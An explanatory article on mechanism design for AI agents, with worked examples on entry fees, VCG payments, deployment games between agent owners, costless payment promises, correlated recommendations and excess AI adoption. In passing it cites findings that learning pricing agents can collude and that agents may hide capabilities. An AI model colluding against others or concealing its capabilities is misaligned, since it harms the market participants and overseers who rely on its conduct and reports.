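# Mechanism design for AI agents: how rules can shape how many are deployed and how they compete

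## What mechanism design is, and what there is to steer

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules that would bring it about. Game theorists usually take the rules of an auction or a vote as fixed and study what self-interested participants will do under them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz set out the framework for mechanism design in papers published in 1960 and 1972, and he shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for work on the theory. Governments have used it to sell radio spectrum, and search engines use it to sell advertising.

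Some of the participants are now AI agents, meaning software that makes decisions and acts on someone's behalf. An agent's owner is the person or firm that deploys it and receives its payoff. The designer is whoever sets the rules under which these agents interact, such as a marketplace, a regulator, or a firm that runs many agents of its own. The designer can change the payoffs from different choices, but usually cannot look inside the agents or give their owners orders.

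### Games, equilibria and dominant strategies

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number, usually an amount of money, that measures how well the player does. Suppose two owners, A and B, each run an agent that queries the same price-comparison server. Each agent can send requests at a moderate or a heavy rate. Heavy use gets the agent's owner fresher prices but slows the server for the other agent. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

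| | B moderate | B heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **A moderate** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A heavy** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B's agent sends moderate traffic, A gets 6 from sending moderate traffic and 8 from sending heavy traffic. If B's agent sends heavy traffic, A gets 1 from moderate traffic and 3 from heavy. Heavy traffic is better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. The same is true for B, so both agents send heavy traffic and each owner gets 3, although each would have got 6 if both agents had sent moderate traffic.

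Heavy use by both is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Many games have equilibria but no dominant strategy. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, so a driver choosing a side has to predict what other drivers will do. Designers try hard to create dominant strategies because a player who has one doesn't need to predict the others.

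The problem at the server is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on others rather than on the player whose choice causes it. When A's agent switches from moderate to heavy use, A gains 2 and B loses 5, whichever rate B's agent uses. If the server's operator charges 5 for heavy use, it brings A 3 against a moderate B and −2 against a heavy B, so moderate use is dominant. Both agents then choose moderate use, each owner gets 6, and nobody pays the charge. Any charge above 2 would have this effect, but a charge of 5 equals the harm to the other owner. An owner with an unusually urgent job, who gains more than 5 from heavy use, would therefore still choose it, and social welfare (the sum of all players' payoffs) would be higher.

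Externalities can be benefits too. A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. A shared list of fraudulent sellers would be a public good for the owners of shopping agents, and each owner would have a reason to let the others pay for its upkeep.

### The second-price auction

To set the charge at 5, the operator had to know how much a slow server costs B, and B may be the only one who knows that. This is private information, and a player's private facts (its preferences, costs and capabilities) make up its type. The operator could ask B, but B will exaggerate if reporting a bigger number benefits it more.

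A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the players' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. It is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a dominant strategy. Whether an auction is strategy-proof can depend on its payment rule. Consider an auction meant to give one item to the bidder who values it most. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, gives an example in which the item goes to the wrong bidder. One bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 2, but the second wrongly believes that the first values it at only ½. The second therefore bids slightly more than ½ and loses to the first.

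William Vickrey's 1961 remedy was to have the highest bidder win but pay the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to you and you have one rival.

If the rival bids 8, a bid of 10 wins, and you pay 8 and gain 2. Bidding 9 or 15 changes nothing, since the price is still 8, but bidding 7 loses you the item and the gain. If the rival bids 12, a bid of 10 loses and you gain nothing. To win, you would have to bid above 12 and pay 12 for something worth 10 to you, which would leave you 2 worse off. Your bid decides only whether you win, because the rival's bid sets the price. A bid of 10 wins exactly when winning is worth the price, so you don't need to predict what the rival will bid.

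### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The price of 8 in that auction equals the externality you impose on the rival, who would have won an item worth 8 to them if you had stayed away. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended the idea well beyond single items, producing the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG. The designer collects reported values, picks the outcome with the highest total, and charges each winner the loss its presence causes everyone else.

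Varian gives an example with three identical units and two buyers. The first buyer values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, the second at 9, 7 and 6. The best split gives two units to the first buyer (worth 18) and one to the second (worth 9). Without the first buyer, the second would have had all three units, worth 22 instead of 9, so the first buyer pays the difference, 13. Without the second, the first would have had 23 instead of 18, so the second pays 5.

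In symbols, let $x^*$ be the outcome that maximises total reported value and $x^{-i}$ the outcome that would maximise it if player $i$ were absent. Player $i$ pays

$$p_i = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*),$$

where $v_j$ is the value that player $j$ reports. Subtract this from what player $i$ gets out of $x^*$. Player $i$ is left with its own true value plus everyone else's reported value, minus a sum that its report cannot affect. The designer is already maximising total reported value. By telling the truth, player $i$ makes the designer maximise precisely the thing that player $i$ cares about.

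VCG depends on payments. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes, and players may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule that leaves every outcome possible is dictatorship, where one player always gets its favourite. Their result doesn't apply to VCG because VCG assumes that a given payment changes every player's payoff by the same amount, whatever the outcome.

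One drawback is that when a group uses it to decide on a joint project, the payments generally don't add up to the project's cost, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). It also doesn't maximise a seller's revenue. Varian mentions that New Zealand sold spectrum by second-price auction with no minimum price, and regretted it. For software, it also poses a computational problem. Nisan and Ronen point out in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001) that finding the best outcome is often intractable, as when bidders want bundles of items, and that using a good approximation instead usually destroys the incentive to be truthful.

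### The revelation principle

A designer could imagine endless other mechanisms, with many rounds or unusual messages, but the revelation principle narrows the search. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which players only report their types, that has a truth-telling equilibrium with the same outcome.

A first-price auction with two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, illustrates the proof. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The auctioneer could instead ask bidders to report their values and enter half of each report as the bid. A bidder who gained by lying to the auctioneer would also have gained by bidding something other than half its value in the original auction, which is impossible in equilibrium, so bidders tell the truth. The same construction works for any mechanism, because the designer can carry out the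 players' equilibrium strategies for them. Therefore, if no truthful direct mechanism reaches a goal, no other mechanism will either.

The principle assumes that players have well-defined preferences, maximise their expected payoff, and play the equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) stresses that each player's message must also depend only on its own type. If players know one another's types and act on that knowledge, the principle can fail. The designer must also commit to the rules in advance. If a seller invites truthful bids, sees a bid of 10, and then announces a minimum price of 9.99, bidders will not bid truthfully again.

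The outcome also depends on which equilibrium the players settle on. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, describes a reporting game in which two agents each get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds across all environments only for a designer who assumes that the players will pick the equilibrium the designer likes best. Payments can solve much of this problem. If each player's payoff depends only on its own type, types are statistically independent, money enters payoffs additively and the designer can set payments freely, then some direct mechanism has truth-telling as its only equilibrium and brings the designer as close as desired to the original payoff. This result still assumes that the players find an equilibrium.

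The principle also does not guarantee a practical mechanism. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the truthful version need not be "simple, fast or computable".

### From economics to software

Researchers in distributed AI brought these ideas to machines in the early 1990s. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (1996, submitted in 1993) considered computers that different parties had designed independently and that had to deal with one another. Varian then suggested that game theory's "hyper-rational" picture of behaviour, a poor fit for people, might suit software well. He also saw a new danger, because a purchasing agent needs its owner's maximum price, and a seller who learns that figure can charge exactly that much. Nisan and Ronen, who credit the distributed AI researchers,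 formalised the subject in computer science in a paper whose first version appeared in 1999. They started from the premise that computers on the internet belong to different people and will probably do what benefits their owners, whatever the protocol prescribes. By 2010 Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, in *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms*, were describing the design of rules as the complement to the design of intelligent agents.

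Varian's hope depended on agents that calculate, but many agents learn instead. They adjust their play based on past payoffs and may never reason about the rules.

The standard simple example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate of each action's value in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the payoff it just received. If the estimate for "bid 10" is 1, the auction yields 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The full rule also adds the discounted value of the next situation to the payoff. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable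 pace, and the average payoff of an action depends only on the situation and the action. The last condition fails when there are other learners in the market, because the payoff from a given bid shifts as they change their bids. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found that such agents can learn to collude even where competing is a dominant strategy.

A no-regret learner is an agent whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Suppose an agent earned 150 over 100 auctions, and the best fixed bid, 10 every time, would have earned 200 against the same rival bids. Its regret is 50, or 0.5 per auction. For a no-regret learner, regret per auction shrinks towards zero (or below it) as play goes on. The definition covers many algorithms, and it is useful because an observer can check it from a record of play instead of assuming equilibrium.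 *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) lists a class of games, called smooth games, in which any no-regret play keeps social welfare within a fixed factor of the best possible.

### Four things a designer may try to change

Rules can steer how many AI agents enter, even if they only govern traffic. In the server example, if running an agent costs its owner 4, two heavy users without the charge get 3 each and lose 1 after costs, so at least one owner would do better to stay out. With the charge, each gets 6 and clears 2, so both enter. Entrants can be hard to count, though, because one owner can control several. Varian recounts how Ucom won an Australian satellite-television licence in 1993 with a bid of A$212 million, then defaulted. The licence passed to the second-highest bidder, which was also Ucom. Ucom defaulted several more times before paying A$117 million.

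A designer may also care about how much an advantage in skill is worth and, relatedly, which agents owners choose to send. Suppose the earlier auction, where you value the item at 10 and a rival bids 8, used first-price rules. An agent that forecasts rivals well bids 8.01 and gains 1.99. A crude agent that always bids half its owner's value bids 5 and gets nothing. Under second-price rules, both agents can simply bid 10 and gain 2. If the forecaster costs 1 more per auction to run, it is worth using only under the first-price rule. The second-price rule removes only the advantage of outguessing rivals. An agent that finds a better use for the item, and so raises its value to the owner, still earns more under either rule.

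Rules can also steer how agents behave once they take part, such as whether they bid truthfully, compete on price, or contribute to things they all use. Classical theory has mostly studied this behaviour. Novikov observes that mechanism design takes the participants, their possible actions and their information as given, whereas the Russian tradition of control in organisations also treats the set of participants as something to control. Newer work on AI often starts with the agent already in place too. For example, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, prove a revelation principle for agents that can hide capabilities but cannot fake them. But owners decide what to send before any auction opens, and each owner's best choice depends on what the others send.

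## Choosing which AI agent to deploy as a game

### How many agents enter

An owner's first choice is whether to deploy an agent at all. Suppose that identical agents search a marketplace for underpriced goods to resell. If $n$ agents search, each earns its owner $12 - n$, because they compete for the same bargains. An owner who stays out earns 2 from another use of the money. Owners keep entering until there are ten agents and each earns 2, since an eleventh would earn only 1. The ten owners then earn no more than they would if the marketplace did not exist.

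The total gain over staying out is $n(10 - n)$, which peaks at 25 with five agents. When a sixth enters, its owner gains 4 but the other five lose 1 each, so the total falls by 1. The sixth owner enters anyway because the other owners bear the loss of 5.

An entry fee of 5 keeps the number of agents at five. The fifth agent earns 7, leaving its owner with 2 after the fee, the same as staying out. A sixth would leave its owner with only 1. The owners gain nothing from the fee because whoever collects it keeps all 25. A designer who wants owners to benefit can share the money among all potential entrants, including those who stay out. Returning it only to those who enter would cancel the fee, and too many agents would be deployed again.

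Under a cap of five agents, each owner who gets a place gains 5. If places go to the first to arrive, owners will spend up to 5 each on arriving first, which can use up the gain. If a lottery allocates the places, some may go to owners who would make little use of them. Auctioning five licences avoids both problems, and if the owners are identical, the price rises to 5, the same as the fee.

The designer has to know the payoffs to set any of these numbers. Suppose demand has grown, so that each agent now earns $16 - n$. The best number of agents is now seven, for a total gain of 49. The old fee lets in nine agents and the old cap lets in five, and both produce a gain of 45. With the licence auction, the designer could at least notice the mistake, because bids would rise from 5 to 9.

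This counts only the owners' gains. If earnings fall with $n$ because the agents undercut one another on price, customers gain much of what the owners lose, and five agents may be too few. A cap can also leave customers with only one seller if one owner fills all five places with copies of the same agent.

### The deployment game

Owners who enter must also decide which agent to send. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2026 position paper, treat this decision as its own game. Each owner $i$ picks an agent $a_i$ from a set $A_i$ of available agents, which may differ in their language model, instructions, tools or training. The agents then interact, and $u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is owner $i$'s expected payoff from that interaction after paying for the agent. This is the deployment game (Madmon and Tennenholtz call it the agent design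 game). It is an ordinary game like the one at the price-comparison server, except that the strategies are whole agents and the payoffs already include the effects of all the haggling between them.

The main example has two owners, Player 1 and Player 2, whose agents bargain over a contract. Player 1 chooses between a strong, costly model and a cheap one. Player 2 has the same choice and can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

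| | Player 1 strong | Player 1 cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2 cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2 strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2 cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is better for Player 1 in every row, and the cheap model with the tool is better for Player 2 in both columns. The equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where the payoffs total 7.80. Both owners would be better off if they used strong models and Player 2 left the tool off, which would raise the total to 8.14, although Player 1 would gain only 0.01.

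The formulas behind the table show why Player 2 uses the tool. When both models are cheap, the tool raises the value of the contract from 10 to 10.24 but costs 0.91 to run, so it is a loss overall. But it also raises Player 2's share of the contract from 45% to 53%, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for Player 2. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose these parameters to illustrate the problem, so the example shows that such a trap is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

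If the platform bans the tool, both owners still choose cheap models, and their payoffs are 4.62 and 3.85. The total of 8.47 is the highest in the table, but Player 1 gains 0.72 while Player 2 loses 0.05, so Player 2 has a reason to get round the ban, perhaps by looking up the prices beforehand and writing them into the agent's instructions. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that bans encourage owners to get round them, can stifle useful tools, and suit only platforms that control what the agents can access.

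The platform could charge for the tool instead. Any charge above 0.05 would make Player 2 give up the tool, so Player 2 would still lose 0.05. A charge of 0.72 would match the harm to Player 1, like the charge at the price-comparison server.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) addresses that kind of loss by proposing a mediator to which players can delegate their choice. The mediator tries to make the players who delegate better off without making any of them worse off. In the contract game, this condition rules out the outcome worth 8.47, because Player 2 would lose 0.05. Only the cell worth 8.14 is better than the equilibrium for both owners, so avoiding Player 2's loss means giving up 0.33 in total welfare, unless the owners can pay each other.

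### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers a party that can influence a game only by promising to pay players depending on what they all do. The players believe these promises, but the party cannot change the game's rules, forbid anything or fine anyone. The paper calls an outcome $k$-implementable if such promises can make rational players choose it at a cost of at most $k$, where a rational player is one who avoids any strategy that another strategy dominates.

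For some outcomes the cost is zero. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two owners choose whether their negotiating agents will communicate in free-form language or in a structured format. If both choose language, Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 3. If both choose the structured format, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 5. If they choose differently, the agents misunderstand each other and each owner loses 2. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so neither owner knows which to expect. In a third equilibrium, each owner randomises. The formats then clash slightly more than half the time, and the owners' expected combined payoff is 1.83, compared with 8 when the formats match.

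The platform now promises to pay a bonus of 8 to either player who chooses language while the other chooses structured. If Player 2 chooses structured, Player 1 now gets 6 from language and 3 from structured. If Player 2 chooses language, Player 1 already preferred language without the bonus. Language is therefore a dominant strategy for Player 1. The same reasoning holds for Player 2, who gets 6 from language and 5 from structured when Player 1 chooses structured. Both players choose language, so their formats match and the platform doesn't have to pay a bonus.

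In an earlier draft, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) used a single promise of 6 to Player 1. That promise makes language dominant for Player 1, but Player 2 still has to predict Player 1's choice. With the pair of larger promises, neither player has to predict the other's choice.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outcome $z$ can be implemented at zero cost exactly when it is already an equilibrium. Otherwise the lowest cost is

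$$k(z) = \sum_i \Big( \max_{x_i} u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z) \Big),$$

where $z_{-i}$ stands for what everyone except player $i$ does in $z$. Each term is the most that player $i$ could gain by being the only one to depart from $z$, and the payer has to match it.

In the contract game, getting both owners to use strong models without the tool would cost the platform 1.74 (0.93 for Player 1 and 0.81 for Player 2) and raise total welfare by 0.34. The outcome worth 8.47 costs only 0.05, because Player 1 already wants the cheap model and Player 2 needs just enough to make up for losing the tool. This is the same result as under the ban, but the payment leaves nobody worse off.

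These calculations assume that the payer can see what each player did, which here means knowing which model and tools each agent uses. They also assume that somebody is in a position to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz think this is plausible on commercial platforms that already meter and price their services, but point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could pay.

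Agents can also collude against the payer. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's opening example, two agents choose between a fast service provider, worth 6 to an agent using it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. If they share a provider, it is worth half as much to each. The payer promises 10 to the first agent if both pick the fast provider, and 10 to the second if both pick the slow one. The first agent then picks the fast provider and the second picks the slow one, so the payer owes nothing. But if they agree to both pick the fast one, they get 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 in total instead of 10, and can share the extra 6. Monderer and Tennenholtz warn of this, and note that a malfunction could also trigger the payment.

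The formula also requires the payer to know everyone's payoffs. A payer who knows them can bring about any outcome with enough money, but Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when payoffs are private, no amount of money will bring about certain outcomes.

### Private recommendations and selective disclosure

The promises in the format game always favour one owner, who gets 5 while the other gets 3. A mediator can fix this by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to recommend language to both owners or structured to both. Each owner's expected payoff is then 4, and each does best to follow the recommendation if the other does. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 and called it correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying while the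 others obey.

Keeping recommendations secret makes no difference in the format game, where each recommendation reveals the other, but it can matter a great deal in other games. Suppose two agents share a data feed. If both use it lightly, each owner gets 6. If one uses it heavily, that owner gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both use it heavily, the feed fails and both owners get 0. Without a mediator, if nobody randomises, one agent uses the feed heavily and the other lightly in equilibrium, for a total payoff of 9.

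A mediator now chooses with equal probability among three combinations: both light, only the first heavy, and only the second heavy. It then privately tells each owner which use to choose. An owner told "heavy" knows that the other was told "light", and obeys because heavy use brings 7 and light use 6. An owner told "light" thinks the other is equally likely to have been told either one. Light use then brings an average of 4 and heavy use 3.5, so this owner obeys too. The two owners' combined payoff averages 10. If the recommendations were public, an owner who saw "light" for both would switch to heavy use, and the scheme would fail.

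Monderer and Tennenholtz show that, for any correlated equilibrium, the payer can promise payments that make following the equilibrium's recommendations a dominant strategy for each player, again without ever having to pay.

A platform that knows something the owners don't can also influence them through what it reveals. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, owners set how adventurous their agents are, and each wants to match the users' taste $\theta$. Only the platform observes $\theta$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The platform wants the average setting to follow $\theta$ but also wants variety. If it reveals nothing, every owner chooses 0. If it publishes $\theta$, every owner matches it exactly and all the agents are alike.

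With two owners, the platform can recommend $\theta/2 + e$ to one and $\theta/2 - e$ to the other, where $e$ is random noise. The noise cancels out in the average but keeps the agents different. If $e$ has a standard deviation of ½, each recommendation is also its recipient's best estimate of $\theta$, so both owners follow their recommendations. An owner's average squared error is then ½, compared with 1 if the platform discloses nothing and 0 if it publishes $\theta$. The owners would therefore prefer publication, but selective disclosure serves the goals of whoever holds the information, which here is a platform that wants variety.

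### A case study with bargaining models

Madmon and Tennenholtz also build a deployment game from recorded play in GLEE, a benchmark in which language models play economic games against one another. Two owners, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them by alternating offers, with Alice's agent going first. The payoffs are each pair's average results across dozens of settings, which differ in features such as the cost of delay and what each side knows. The game has one equilibrium, in which Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a total payoff of about 0.073.

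Madmon and Tennenholtz suppose that the platform offers only Google's Gemini models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash. The new equilibrium raises total welfare by about 11%. Leaving out Gemini 1.5 Flash is essential, because including it creates a second equilibrium in which both owners choose it and do worse than with no restriction. A platform that limited its catalogue without knowing the payoffs could easily do harm. They suggest that the platform could instead offer the whole Gemini family and use unpaid promises to select the best equilibrium.

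In the other scheme, every model stays available. The platform draws a pair of models at random from a chosen distribution, recommends one to each owner, and gives vouchers, such as computing credits, when both owners comply. Finding the best distribution and vouchers is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Total welfare rises to 0.0952, 29.6% above the starting point, or about 20% after subtracting the vouchers' cost of 0.0073.

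The agents in this study actually bargained, but no owner picked an agent and no platform made a recommendation. The gains are therefore theoretical predictions that assume owners know the payoff table and play its equilibrium. The table covers models from 2024 and 2025, and a platform would have to estimate the payoffs again whenever owners gained a new option.

### When firms adopt too much AI

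Several economic models apply similar reasoning to the decision to use AI at all. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, study investment firms that choose between AI and human analysts. AI systems trained on similar data find the same mispriced assets, so the extra return from using AI shrinks as the share of firms using it, $\phi$, grows. Human analysts make more independent judgements, so crowding hurts them less. A firm's gain from adopting AI is

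$$(\text{AI return} - \text{human return}) - c + \gamma(\phi - d),$$

where $c$ is the cost of adoption. The last term is a career concern. Fund managers risk their reputations by being out of step with their industry, $d$ is the adoption rate in a manager's peer group, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the concern. Meng and Chen conclude that adoption goes beyond the socially best share. They attribute part of the excess to career concerns and the rest to fragility, since similar systems tend to sell at the same moment in a crisis and no firm pays for that risk. They name the result after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

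A simple example shows how much of this depends on $\gamma$. Suppose AI's advantage after costs is $5 - 10\phi$ and $d$ is zero. Without career concerns, adoption stops at half the firms, because each adopter makes AI less attractive to the next, just as each entrant did in the marketplace. With $\gamma = 5$, the gain becomes $5 - 5\phi$ and every firm adopts, even though each then earns 5 less than it would with human analysts. A rival's adoption makes a firm more willing to adopt only if $\gamma$ is above 10, the rate at which crowding reduces the advantage. Without career concerns, firms could still adopt too much because they ignore crowding and fragility, but not because their rivals had adopted. Meng and Chen's proof that a Red Queen equilibrium exists also requires $\gamma$ to exceed a threshold.

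Their finding that AI earns firms nothing overall is also less general than it looks. The definition of a Red Queen equilibrium already requires that AI bring zero net return to the marginal firm, which is indifferent about adopting it. In the marketplace, the owners were identical, so if the last entrant earned nothing, neither did anyone else. Meng and Chen let costs differ, and a firm with lower costs than the marginal one should keep some profit.

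The size of the excess is also uncertain. In their introduction, Meng and Chen put the socially best share below both the share that makes prices most accurate and the share that makes markets most stable, but in a later proposition they put it between the two. Their evidence comes largely from simulations. For example, they report a 42% rise in the similarity of institutions' portfolios, but those portfolios are synthetic and calibrated to US regulatory filings. They propose taxing firms whose trades are too closely correlated, which would address fragility more directly than it would address managers' fear of standing out.

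Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, get excess adoption without any career concerns. In their model, $N$ identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves $s$ in wages, but the displaced worker then spends less on the industry's products, which costs the industry $\ell$ in sales. The firm that automates bears only $\ell/N$ of that loss. Each further task is also harder to automate, at a rate $k$. A firm acting alone therefore automates a fraction $(s - \ell/N)/k$, whereas the firms' joint profit would be highest at $(s - \ell)/k$. The gap is

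$$\frac{\ell(1 - 1/N)}{k}.$$

In one illustrative case (seven firms, $s = 0.7$, $\ell = 0.35$ and $k = 1$), firms automate 65% of tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so automating 65% is a dominant strategy. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate, because the choice that maximises a firm's profit also maximises any fixed fraction of it. A tax of 0.30 per automated task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals, reduces automation to 35%, much as the entry fee of 5 did for the marketplace.

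This result depends on what happens to the displaced workers. The gap disappears if they recover all their lost income, and it reverses if they find better-paid work, in which case firms automate too little. The gap also disappears if there is only one firm, because that firm bears the whole loss itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect too much automation because, they argue, past displacement has left workers with lasting losses.

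In other models, excess adoption has less to do with competition. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) assumes that private decision-makers care less than society does about people's future ability to handle unfamiliar problems. If AI use erodes that ability, excess adoption follows almost immediately. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, focus on short-sightedness. In their example, an unskilled worker gets a reward of 15 for handing an instructive task to AI and 10 for doing it personally. Doing the task also gives the worker a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled, and a skilled worker can get 100 from a novel task. A worker who thinks ahead therefore does the instructive task. A worker who delegates it out of short-sightedness bears the loss, so better information might be enough to prevent the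 mistake and a tax may be unnecessary.

Adoption can also be too low. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents, human or artificial, that divide their spending between their own products and each other's. An agent gets back the money it spends on the other's products only if the other buys something in return. Suppose two agents have equal funds and each gets three times as much value per dollar from the other's products as from its own. If both spent everything on each other's products, each would be three times as well off as without trade. Yet no trade is always an equilibrium, because an agent that keeps buying when the other never buys back eventually runs out of money. A fee on adoption would make it even harder for the agents to start trading.

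## How a newly released model can change the rules of a market

### When an extra option makes players worse off

An extra option can hurt a player in a game because the other players may respond to it, whereas someone choosing alone can ignore it. If the price-comparison server allowed only moderate traffic, each owner would get a payoff of 6. Once agents can also send heavy traffic, both do, and each owner gets 3.

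In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed a similar effect in road networks, where a new shortcut can attract so many drivers that everyone's journey takes longer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the effect in hiring. Two firms rank the same candidates, each using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. They hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, so both firms may adopt it. But the firm that hires second then takes the next name on the same list, mistakes included, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. The firms can end up with worse hires on average than before the algorithm existed.

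This damage has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved for a more general version of the hiring game that the total value of the hires in any equilibrium is at least half the best the firms could achieve. They call this reassuring, although they also show that the loss can approach half. The proof assumes that each source of advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. Without a condition like this, the loss has no limit.

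An option can also matter when nobody uses it. In the format game from the previous section, two owners choose whether their agents communicate in free-form language or a structured format, and Player 2 prefers the structured format. Suppose both have settled on it, and a supplier then offers Player 1 a third format. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 language | Player 2 structured |
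|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |
| **Player 1 third format** | 4, 1 | 4, 0 |

The third format is better for Player 1 than structured in both columns, so Player 2 can no longer expect Player 1 to choose structured. In the two remaining rows, Player 2 does better with language. Player 1 then chooses language too, because it yields 5 and the third format yields only 4. Adding the third format therefore lowers Player 2's payoff by 2, even though neither player uses it.

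*Strategy additions and equilibrium selection* (Samuelson, 1990) proves that adding at most one strategy per player, with suitable payoffs, can turn any equilibrium in which nobody randomises into the only outcome left after players repeatedly rule out dominated strategies.

### Adding a regulator to the deployment game

*The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies what happens when a regulator sets the rules in response to the available models. Two owners, Alice and Bob, play a deployment game in which each picks a language model from the same list. Before they choose, the regulator picks the rules under which the models will interact, aiming for either fairness or efficiency. For each possible set of rules, the regulator works out which models the owners would choose in equilibrium and how well the result would score on that aim. It adopts the rules with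 the best score. Another model then joins the list, available to both owners, and the regulator repeats the calculation.

The payoffs come from GLEE, the benchmark behind the bargaining case study in the previous section. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, collected about 80,000 games, containing 587,000 decisions, between the same 13 language models. The games are of three kinds:

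- In bargaining, the agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay reduces what they get.
- In negotiation, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of an item that they may value differently.
- In persuasion, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to convince a buyer to pay a fixed price for it, over 20 rounds.

The games cover 1,320 configurations, which differ in features such as the amount at stake and the cost of delay. The regulator controls only some of these features. In bargaining, it decides whether each agent knows how costly delay is to the other, whether the agents can send free-form messages, and whether the game has a known limit of 12 rounds or a much longer limit that the agents don't know. These three choices give eight possible sets of rules. Persuasion also has eight, and negotiation has 12.

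Efficiency in bargaining is the share of the money that survives delay. If Alice's share of the split is $p$, fairness is

$$1 - 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side takes everything.

No pair of models had played every configuration, so Shapira and colleagues used regression to estimate each pair's average payoffs under each set of rules. For each set, the estimates form a payoff table like the one for the contract game, but with a row and a column for each model on the list. A standard algorithm then searches the table for Nash equilibria, including those in which the owners randomise. If it finds several, the payoffs and the regulator's score are averages over all of them.

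### The case of Alice and Bob

In the main example, Alice and Bob bargain under a regulator that maximises fairness. The list initially contains Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama. The fairest rules hide each agent's cost of delay from the other, allow messages and set a limit of 12 rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro then joins the list.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
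|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After, old rules** | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| **After, new rules** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

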